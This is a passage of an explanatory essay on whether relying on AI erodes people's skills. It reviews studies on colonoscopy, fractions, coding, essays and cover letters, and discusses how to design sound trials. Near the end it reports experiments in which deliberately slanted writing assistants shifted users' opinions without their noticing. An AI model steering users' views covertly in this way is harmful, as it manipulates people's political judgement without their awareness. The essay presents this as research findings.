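Given the statistical uncertainty alone, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If AI raises the old rate by a fifth, the break-even could therefore be anywhere from about 22% to about 65%.

The study was also observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but the patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

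Most of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at clinics where they started high, and unusually high results tend to move back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the most concerning kind, did not change.

Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI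 and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided skill was measured. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination units for three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Even so, 77% of US physicians in a survey reported by Scientific American feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

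The Polish result gives a clinic good reason to measure its own unaided rate, but it isn't strong enough to justify refusing the software. The case for the software is also incomplete. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it because the evidence on cancer cases and deaths was so uncertain.

Trainees need a different calculation because they have no earlier rate to lose. For them, b is the rate they would have reached by learning without AI, which nobody can observe. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that AI could hide a trainee's weakness until somebody takes the AI away. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by European transplant specialists, calls this kind of failure "never-skilling". However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,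 Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, although the study assessed only six doctors.

### When doing the task is the point

The break-even formula works for colonoscopy because the patient wants the adenoma found and has little reason to mind who or what finds it. The formula measures only results, so it can't settle cases where it matters that people do the task themselves. Danaher cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a best man who pays someone else to write his wedding speech. The bought speech might be funnier, but it would still seem disrespectful. School essays on the causes of the First World War are an even clearer case, because nobody needs the essays themselves and a teacher sets them so that each pupil will have written one.

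The same distinction helps when the machine is better than any person, as AI now is in much of mathematics. Danaher's rule applies less often as machines improve, because the practical benefits of using them are then seldom slight. A better machine also provides a gain that makes up for the lost skill, so the loss isn't erosive in Appiah's sense, although people still need reserves as long as the machine can fail. Skills that AI can't simulate are the least secure basis for a list of what to keep. Chatbots already give moral advice that people accept, and a voter can hand a moral question to one whether or not its answer comes from real moral thinking.

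Ferdman's test holds up best, since climbing a mountain is still worthwhile even though a helicopter can reach the summit faster. On her view, mathematics would still be worth learning if machines found every proof first. Understanding also has practical uses. Appiah recalls the physicist Victor Weisskopf telling colleagues who brought him computer printouts, "I don't think you understand the answer." An engineer who doesn't understand a forecast for the water mains may not notice that the software has answered the wrong question. An essay from the Prindle Institute adds that very capable AI might remind people that they value things besides efficient production. It cites the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who valued the imperfections of handmade work because they revealed the maker's mind.

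### Who draws up the list

Danaher leaves the decision about which tasks are valuable in themselves partly to the individual and partly to the norms of their society. Ferdman takes her list of capacities from perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing certain human capacities. People who want something else from life can fairly object. A monk who has given up making his own plans, or a violinist who neglects everything but the violin, doesn't have the well-rounded life she describes, but neither is obviously making a mistake.

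The fundamental skills approach depends less on shared values, because people with very different aims all need to make informed decisions and settle disputes with their neighbours. It still isn't neutral, since a religious community that values obedience above independent judgement would write a different list of skills.

The people who list the skills to keep may have a stake in the result. An AI company gains from a short list, while a profession that teaches or tests a skill gains from including it. Boyd notes that universities, think tanks and AI companies have set up ethics bodies, and describes a new council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which begins by asking "who do we hope to become?" The answer is likely to depend on who sits on the council. The Greek bakers in Boston might well have listed judging bread by eye as a skill to keep, but the people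 who got jobs after them had less reason to.

Even disinterested people will tend to misjudge which skills must be kept. Hedoin observes in *AI and Individuality* that harm to capacities we already have and can describe is easy to see, while a tool's benefits may become obvious only afterwards, and deeper changes in how people make ideas their own may be hard to put into words at all. A list drawn up today will therefore probably overrate familiar skills and miss something important, so whoever draws it up should expect to revise it. The more they rely on compulsion, the better their reasons need to be. Parents can act on their own idea of a good life, but a state school needs reasons that families with different ideas could accept, and an official needs very strong reasons to impose any list on adults in their private lives.

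### An essay, a tax form and a council vote

Children writing their first essays should all do the reasoning themselves. Appiah says that a term paper teaches students to build an argument step by step, weigh evidence and organise material. Nobody knows which pupils will later need these skills for a town meeting or a job, and a twelve-year-old can't yet judge what she would be giving up. It is therefore wrong to require only that "enough people" learn these skills, since that would mean choosing early which children will do the thinking. But pupils don't have to do every part of the task themselves. A spelling checker takes away little of what the essay is meant to teach, whereas a chatbot that supplies the argument defeats its purpose. Once pupils can build an argument alone, there is less reason to require it every time.

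By almost any of these tests, an adult can leave his tax return to software. For most people it is a chore that takes a few hours a year, and society needs only some people who can prepare and check returns. He should still understand enough to notice if the software has left out half his income. In the Measure C town, he also needs to know roughly who pays property tax, because he has a vote on the cap. Someone who prepares returns for clients needs to keep more of the skill, since they depend on her to spot errors.

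A councillor deciding whether to put Measure C on the ballot is also an adult, but she isn't acting only for herself. She can ask an AI system to summarise the engineers' report, and if it forecasts burst pipes better than they do, her residents would want her to use its forecasts. But the forecasts don't settle whether pensioners should share the cost, and the people who will pay are entitled to hear her reasons from someone who can answer their objections. She owes them that even if, as in the arithmetic from the clinics, the AI's recommendation would turn out well more often than hers.

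Most residents don't have to read the legal text, partly because they elect councillors to read such texts for them. A council is like the navy's sextant training in that a small group keeps a skill on behalf of everyone else. If every councillor asks a chatbot how to vote, there may be nobody left in the town who has worked through the measure.

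## Test for lost reasoning

A councillor's vote doesn't show whether she could have worked through Measure C without help. To find out, someone has to take the AI away, see what she can do, and compare that with what she could have done if she had never used it. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so researchers compare groups of people, and the results are less reliable when the groups are poorly matched.

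### How to build a sound test

Suppose the town library wants to know whether practising with a chatbot weakens people's ability to check campaign claims about household costs. It recruits 200 residents and writes short exercises, each with a claim and the figures behind it. A sound trial would have five parts:

1. A coin toss decides who may use the chatbot. If residents chose for themselves, the chatbot group might attract people who dislike figures, and it would then do worse whatever the chatbot did to them.
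2. Everyone takes a pretest without help. It shows whether the groups started level, and it lets the library drop people who can't do the exercises at all, by the same rule in both groups.
3. Both groups practise on the same exercises for the same time, one with the chatbot and one without. Tiredness and growing familiarity then affect both groups and can't easily explain a difference between them.
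4. Everyone takes the same unaided test. Scores earned with the chatbot show what person and machine can do together, and may be high even if the person has learned nothing.
5. Some weeks later, everyone takes another unaided test with new exercises. If the gap has closed, it probably came from annoyance at losing the tool or from a lack of warm-up. New exercises also show whether people learned a skill or memorised answers.

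Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ for the same ability afterwards. The library would work out the change for each group and subtract:

effect of the chatbot = (K₁ − K₀ with it) − (K₁ − K₀ without it)

Suppose both groups start at 50. If the chatbot group falls to 45 while the other group stays at 50, the effect is −5. The effect is also −5 if the chatbot group rises to 55 and the other group rises to 60. The chatbot group loses skill in the first case and gains less than the other group in the second. Both count as deskilling, but a test given only at the end could not distinguish them.

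Researchers usually report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. With 100 in each group, the library would have that chance of detecting a d of 0.4 but would probably miss one of 0.2. Small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large gap stands out from chance in a small sample.

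### Fractions and reading passages with the AI taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with most of these parts but no delayed retest. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for sessions of about 15 minutes and used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the assistant.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use the AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant had been given each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. It was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The group given the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone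 throughout, and skipped more of them.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept weak members of the kind the other group lost. If everyone removed would have scored zero on the final problems, the true averages would be about 54% without AI and 55% with it, and the gap would disappear. That is the extreme case, but it means the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

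The second experiment fixed the flaw. Its 667 recruits first attempted three easy fraction problems unaided, and the researchers excluded those who got none right or failed the attention check, about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The group without AI had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

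| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising alone | d | Skipped (with AI / alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading with pretest | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The third experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question presents two short, opposing texts and asks how the author of one would respond to the other. In one question, an analyst predicts that a library system will face longer queues and tighter budgets if it drops late fees, and two researchers reply that costs settle after a few years. Of all the tasks in these experiments, this one is the most like weighing the arguments over Measure C. The effect was about twice as large as in the second experiment, but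 it is based on 168 people, one pretest question and three final ones. It remained when Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

Fan summarizes the whole paper with a d of about 0.42, but that figure comes from the smallest experiment. The effect in the largest experiment was less than half that size. Anyone who sees such a number in a summary should check which experiment it came from.

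### Whether asking for hints is safer

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had been given AI how they had used it. Of these, 61% said they mainly got direct answers, 27% said they asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. These groups solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the final problems, respectively, compared with 77% for participants who never had AI.

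People chose how to use the AI instead of being randomly assigned, so this comparison can't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does none. The groups didn't differ significantly on the pretest, which is some reassurance, but three easy problems are a crude measure. The best reason for doubt is that people who ignored the AI beat the group without AI by 12 points, even though both practised alone. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined from the start, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. Liu and colleagues say that these findings are not necessarily causal.

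### What fifteen minutes can show

The AI users probably did worse than the others on the final problems because they had refreshed a rusty skill less, while the others had just practiced it on 11 problems. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. People who asked for answers did score 11 points lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, but the pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems were harder.

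Liu and colleagues put more weight on persistence. They suggest that instant answers reset people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder than before. People who never struggle may also not learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation. People who had been given answers may also have seen little reason to try hard for flat pay once the answers stopped. A delayed retest with a reward for correct answers would help to separate lost skill from lost interest. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

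### Following a wrong answer

Liu's assistant had the correct solutions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examined what people do when the AI is wrong. Its experiments gave rise to the term "cognitive surrender". In the best-known puzzle of the kind they used, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

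In the first study, 359 people solved seven such problems in a laboratory, and 238 of them, chosen at random, could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and a confident explanation of the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Across all three studies, the figure was 73%.

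These percentages probably overstate how often the AI talked people out of a right answer. Its wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway, so some of those who followed it would have given the same answer alone. The effect on scores is a cleaner measure. People without the AI got 46% right. People with it got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong, so right advice raised scores by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 14.

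Those figures imply that if people treated another chatbot the same way, access to it would raise their scores as long as it was right more than 14/(14 + 25), or about 36%, of the time. Even this one, which was wrong about half the time, raised the average slightly. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but their participants couldn't tell when to defer. Access to the AI raised their confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence didn't fall reliably among people who had received more wrong answers.

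A second study, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per problem. This lowered scores overall, but scores still depended on the AI's accuracy. In a third study, with 450 people, the researchers paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. Payment and feedback also raised scores on a problem done without AI from 42% to 64%, a bigger difference than any in Liu's experiments. Effort clearly matters a great deal on short online tests, which is a reason to take loss of interest seriously as an explanation of Liu's results.

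Shaw and Nave measured reliance on AI, but they did not give participants a full unaided test after they had used the AI. The second and third studies did include one problem without AI, placed at random among the rest. Without time pressure or payment, people got it right 47% and 42% of the time, close to the 46% scored by the first study's group without AI. These results hint that using the AI caused no immediate loss of reasoning, but the studies drew on different people, and some met the problem before they had used the AI much. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

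### Learning something new with an assistant

A voter facing her first ballot measure on water finance has no skill in the subject to lose yet. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people in a similar position. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

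According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67% (d = 0.74). The paper reports the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result runs against its commercial interest. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

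The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them the skill. People need the same skill to check code that an AI has written. For Measure C, the equivalent skill would be noticing that a fluent summary has used the wrong year's tax rates.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly relied on it to find and check their errors. They averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. The pattern agrees with Liu's split between answers and hints, but it has the same weakness, since the programmers chose their own methods. The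 86% average is also unreliable because it comes from only two people.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. Online trials need to check for cheating during practice, which makes the two groups more alike and hides a real effect, and on the quiz, which makes the scores meaningless. The last pilot, with 20 people, found an effect size (d) of 1.7, more than twice that of the main study. The researchers had expected the effect to shrink and planned their sample for half the pilot's effect.

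Participants in the main study took the quiz right after the task, so it measured what they had learned in an hour but not what they would remember a month later. They were also working against the clock for a flat fee, which makes delegating to AI attractive. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that do the whole job, because writing questions at least makes people think about the task.

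### Follow-ups over weeks

Studies that tested students some time after they used AI have given conflicting results. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

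Both trials assigned students at random, so their results are hard to dismiss. Together they show that AI doesn't always harm or always help learning. The results might differ because of how students used the AI, but this is still a hypothesis, because students in both trials chose how to use it.

Other long-running evidence is weaker. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates learning React, a toolkit for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill. But struggling students may turn to AI more, and 32 people are too few to settle which came first.

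Fan also describes records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve. Their results on supervised tests of what they remembered got worse, while their unsupervised results got better. This is what one would expect if students were using chatbots when unsupervised. But ChatGPT became available to all the students at once, while other things were also changing, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has the same limit. It finds a real difference between cohorts in how people practise, but cautions that this does not establish AI as the cause.

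### Why surveys mislead

In 2025 Michael Gerlich published a survey of 666 people that linked heavier AI use to more offloading and weaker critical thinking. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe these links as cross-sectional, meaning they were measured at a single point in time. AI may have weakened people's thinking, people who already found critical thinking hard or dull may have turned to AI, or something else, such as age or education, may have influenced both.

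In this made-up example, AI has no effect on reasoning scores, but heavy users still score much lower than light users. Half of a group of 1,000 people enjoy puzzles. These puzzle-lovers average 70 on a reasoning test, and 20% of them use AI heavily. The others average 50, and 80% of them use it heavily. The 500 heavy users are therefore 100 puzzle-lovers and 400 others, with an average of 54, while the 500 light users average 66. A survey would find heavy users 12 points behind, and a careless reader would attribute the gap to AI.

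This kind of sorting happened in Shaw and Nave's first study, where people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, but not for those they haven't thought of. Assigning people to groups at random tends to balance both kinds of difference.

In a 2025 survey by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers (people whose work is mainly mental, such as analysts and lawyers) reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. The survey recorded the effort they reported but did not measure their ability. A worker who saved effort on formatting and put some of it into the argument would truthfully report less effort, and so would a worker who had stopped checking the argument. People can also badly misjudge their own thinking, as the confident participants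 in Shaw and Nave's study did. But they aren't always wrong, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they had.

*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) improves on self-report by giving people seven reasoning problems. Those who agreed that AI had reduced their patience to struggle with problems tended to score lower. But someone who has always given up quickly might also score poorly and blame AI. Surveys of this kind can show which habits are common and worth testing, but not whether a habit has weakened anyone's skills. Both Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin ran their trials partly because the earlier evidence was of this type.

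### The case against a general decline

Even the better experiments don't show that AI makes people less able to think in general. Cash and colleagues expect unused skills to fade but doubt that basic cognitive abilities will. They cite a review of cognitive training, which found that when training does change cognition, people mostly seem to use their existing mental resources more efficiently rather than gain new ones. If training doesn't increase working memory capacity, relying on AI for some mental work may not reduce it.

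That last step is a reasonable guess, but a limit on improvement doesn't prove a limit on decline. Cash and colleagues also mention schooling as an exception, because it appears to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities. If schooling has this effect by making children think hard for years, children who hand much of that thinking to AI might miss part of the benefit. The sceptical case is therefore stronger for adults than for pupils.

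Liu's experiments don't show a general decline in ability. People who practised fractions with AI did worse at fractions, and the same was true of reading questions. To find a general decline, researchers would have to let people practise fractions with AI and then test their reading, or measure their working memory before and after the practice. The colonoscopy study doesn't show one either, since its doctors may have become worse only at finding adenomas.

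Persistence doesn't fit neatly into this division between skills and basic abilities, because willingness to keep trying is neither a learned way of doing one task nor a capacity like memory. Cash and colleagues list the effect of offloading on people's dispositions towards thinking as an open question. If using AI made people give up sooner on everything, many skills could suffer while attention and working memory stayed the same. This seems to me the most plausible way for a general harm to arise, but there is little evidence for it so far. Of Liu's three experiments, the first had the exclusion problem, the second found no significant overall difference in skipping, and the third found a difference of seven percentage points among 168 people answering reading questions.

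Jolakoski and colleagues model mathematically how a person's reasoning and stored knowledge support each other over a lifetime, and how AI might strengthen or weaken that support. For some parameter values, but not others, the stable level of ability disappears and decline could become hard to reverse. The model helps identify the conditions under which ability would collapse, but nobody has measured these values in real users, and Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis.

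### What nobody has measured

AI companies can see millions of conversations but not what their users can do without AI. Researchers can test this in experiments, but mostly with about a thousand people or fewer. No study that Fan reviewed up to May 2026 had, at any meaningful scale, followed people's ordinary use of a general chatbot and then tested the same people without AI, after a delay and on new problems. Fan tried a small version of this with existing data on 181 university students, who did much better on coursework, where they had AI, than in supervised exams. But coursework and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

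No trial in that review has randomly varied how much of the thinking people do. Researchers can assign an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers, but people may still read the hints passively or question the answers closely. This matters for the advice to ask for explanations, because that advice rests largely on comparisons between people who chose to ask for them and people who didn't.

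The trials are short for a question about citizens. Cash and colleagues ask whether a well-established skill fades more slowly than a new one, and how often people would need refresher practice to keep it. A voter who has read town budgets for thirty years may be at less risk from one chatbot summary than someone new to them, but these trials don't measure the difference. They also use problems with a correct answer. None tests how people weigh a proposal like Measure C, where they must decide which facts matter and defend a choice.

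Such a study would have to be large. Fan expects everyday effects to be smaller than laboratory effects, with a d of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2. By the rule of thumb, detecting a d of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people in each group, before allowing for dropouts.

A teacher with 30 pupils can't match that. With 15 in each group, she could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation or more, and every effect in the main experiments by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin was smaller. She would do better to have every pupil practise one topic with AI and another without, switch the topics for half the class, and set an unaided quiz on both a few weeks later. She can then compare each pupil's two scores, which removes most of the differences between pupils that hide small effects. If the class does about equally well on both topics, she has ruled out a large loss on those topics, though a small one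 could build up over the year unnoticed.

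## Test for lost skill in writing and argument

A letter to the newspaper about Measure C has no answer key, so nobody can mark it the way Liu and colleagues marked fraction problems. A tester first has to define the skill a good letter shows. Teachers of rhetoric have argued about that for some 2,400 years, largely because they thought citizens needed the skill.

### Why citizens learned rhetoric

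In fourth-century Athens, citizens debated war and taxes in an open assembly, and people who went to court had to plead their own case before a large jury. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* comes from that world. He defined rhetoric as the ability to see what could persuade people in a given case, so a speaker has to find the persuasive points before choosing the words. He wanted speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question so that they would see the facts clearly and could answer an unfair opponent, not so that they could defend what is wrong. His list of subjects for political speeches starts with public revenue, and he expected anyone who spoke on it to know where the city's money came from. By that standard, the Measure C voter needs to know the figures before she works on her wording.

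Roman teachers such as Cicero later divided the work into finding arguments, ordering them, putting them into words, memorising the speech and delivering it. A letter needs only the first three, and a chatbot can do all three.

People are supposed to find out what they think by searching for arguments. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of Aristotle's time, held that we use the same arguments to persuade others as we use when deliberating alone. A voter writing a letter to say that a tax cap hurts everyone may notice that she can't say how it hurts her. But in 1987 the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished writers who set down what they already know, roughly as it occurs to them, from writers who rework their ideas as they work on the text. If the voter would have written her letter the first way, she loses less by having AI write it.

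### Brain recordings of essay writers

The best-known study of AI and writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is small. It had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used an AI chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and estimated connectivity, meaning how much the signal at one electrode statistically depended on the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people without tools and weakest in chatbot users. Chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them accurately.

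In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Former chatbot users now wrote alone and showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. People who had been writing alone now used the chatbot and, according to the paper's abstract, had better recall. This suggests the appealing rule that people should think first and use the tool afterwards.

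The evidence for that rule is poor. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the original paper's results section says the former chatbot users quoted more accurately after the swap, while its discussion states the opposite. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. By the earlier rule of thumb for trial sizes, groups of 18 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.94 standard deviations or more.

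The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how consistently the researchers had corrected for that. With 1,000 tests and no real effects, chance would produce about 50 "significant" results at the usual threshold. The researchers also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't mean that the brain was less active overall. In one frequency band, the chatbot users had more such connections than people without tools. Even if their connectivity really was weaker, the cause could be lower motivation or a different strategy.

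The findings on memory and ownership are easier to believe. People tend to remember words better when they produced them themselves (the generation effect), so we would expect chatbot users to remember their essays less well. They may have felt less ownership because they had written less of the text, as Stanković and colleagues note. O'Rourke came to feel something similar about her own prose. But the search-engine users quoted their essays as accurately as people with no tools, so relying on a tool was not enough to harm recall. The study included no unaided test of writing skill, so none of this shows that anyone became a worse writer.

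### Learning from an AI editor

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested for lost skill in three experiments with more than 7,000 people. Everyone first tried to improve a badly written cover letter, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as cutting words and making a reply easy. In the first experiment, some people then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to those principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

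People who had practised with AI had typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters on the test. The later experiments compared AI with other kinds of help, including feedback from 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. Separate readers also compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview.

| AI practice compared with | Advantage on the unaided test (d) | Chosen for interview (AI practice / comparison) |
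|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.47 | 54% / 47% |
| Practising alone | 0.38 | 54% / 50% |
| Searching Google for examples and tips | 0.46 | 51% / 47% |
| Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 | 51% / 51% |
| Only looking at a letter the AI had rewritten | No reliable difference | 51% / 52% |

In the first experiment, 87% of participants took another test a day later, and the AI group's advantage over those who practised alone was just as large. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more. Practising alone produced no measurable gain beyond the lesson itself, so it is a weaker comparison for the AI than the professional editors were.

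The table's last row shows that people who only looked at a good letter improved as much as those who edited one with the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing an example.

The tests measured a narrow skill, though. An AI model scored the letters on the same five principles that the practice tool applied, and none of these concerns whether a letter's argument is good. The model's scores agreed well with those of human markers, but the gap was modest when ordinary readers chose between letters.

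### What could explain the difference

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of researchers studied different parts of rhetoric. Kosmyna's participants had to find something to say, while Lira's improved the wording of letters that already had content. Good wording is visible in the finished text, so a reader can copy it. Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics, because a final answer often doesn't show how anyone reached it. Arguments seem closer to mathematics in this way. An example letter on Measure C can show the voter how to phrase a point about the measure's effect on tenants, but not how to notice that effect.

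The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can forget a particular letter and still write the next one better. Lira's participants used AI once, straight after a lesson, whereas Kosmyna's used it repeatedly and had no such lesson. Lira and colleagues leave open what happens with repeated use.

A trial to settle the matter would have people build an argument from scratch, some with AI and some alone. Weeks later, they would all argue a new question without help, and judges would mark their reasons and replies to objections as well as their prose. Neither study ran such a trial. Until someone does, a teacher can reasonably show a class AI-written examples of clear prose, but has much less reason to think that reading AI-written arguments teaches pupils to make their own.

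### When the assistant takes a side

An assistant can also affect its users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

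Two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026, used more contentious subjects, including the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News's *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the assistant offered to complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. On a five-point scale, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who led the team, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that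 warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

The researchers deliberately slanted these assistants, so the results don't show how much an ordinary one would change people's views. They also surveyed people right after the task, when any effect was fresh. Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself, since a friend's good argument can do that too. But the assistant never openly argued with these writers, as a chatbot built to persuade voters might, and it is troubling that so few of them noticed the slant.

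*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with AI suggestions spend their effort judging those suggestions instead of forming their own ideas, yet still feel fully in control. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the slanted assistant had selected the ideas they saw. The research can't establish cause and effect, but it describes a mistake the Measure C voter could easily make. If every suggestion concerns tax bills and none concerns burst pipes, she can agree with each sentence of her letter and still have considered only half the question. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, which is a sensible habit, though he doesn't claim the experiments tested it.

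### Whether everyone's letters start to sound the same

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version, working from the writer's paragraph, a list of their reasons or just a rating of how strongly they agreed. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

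Some 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. With AI, writers seemed more confident (by about 8 points out of 100), more extreme (by 4.5), better educated and less angry. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated, partly because AI changed weak writing most. The least confident-sounding writers gained about 18 points on confidence, and the most confident-sounding gained fewer than 3. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all shifted ratings in the same direction. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but they didn't edit more when warned that AI tends to have this effect.

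AI can change a writer's arguments as well as their tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common when people relied heavily on AI. But participants with access to AI chose how much to use it, and undecided people may have used it more.

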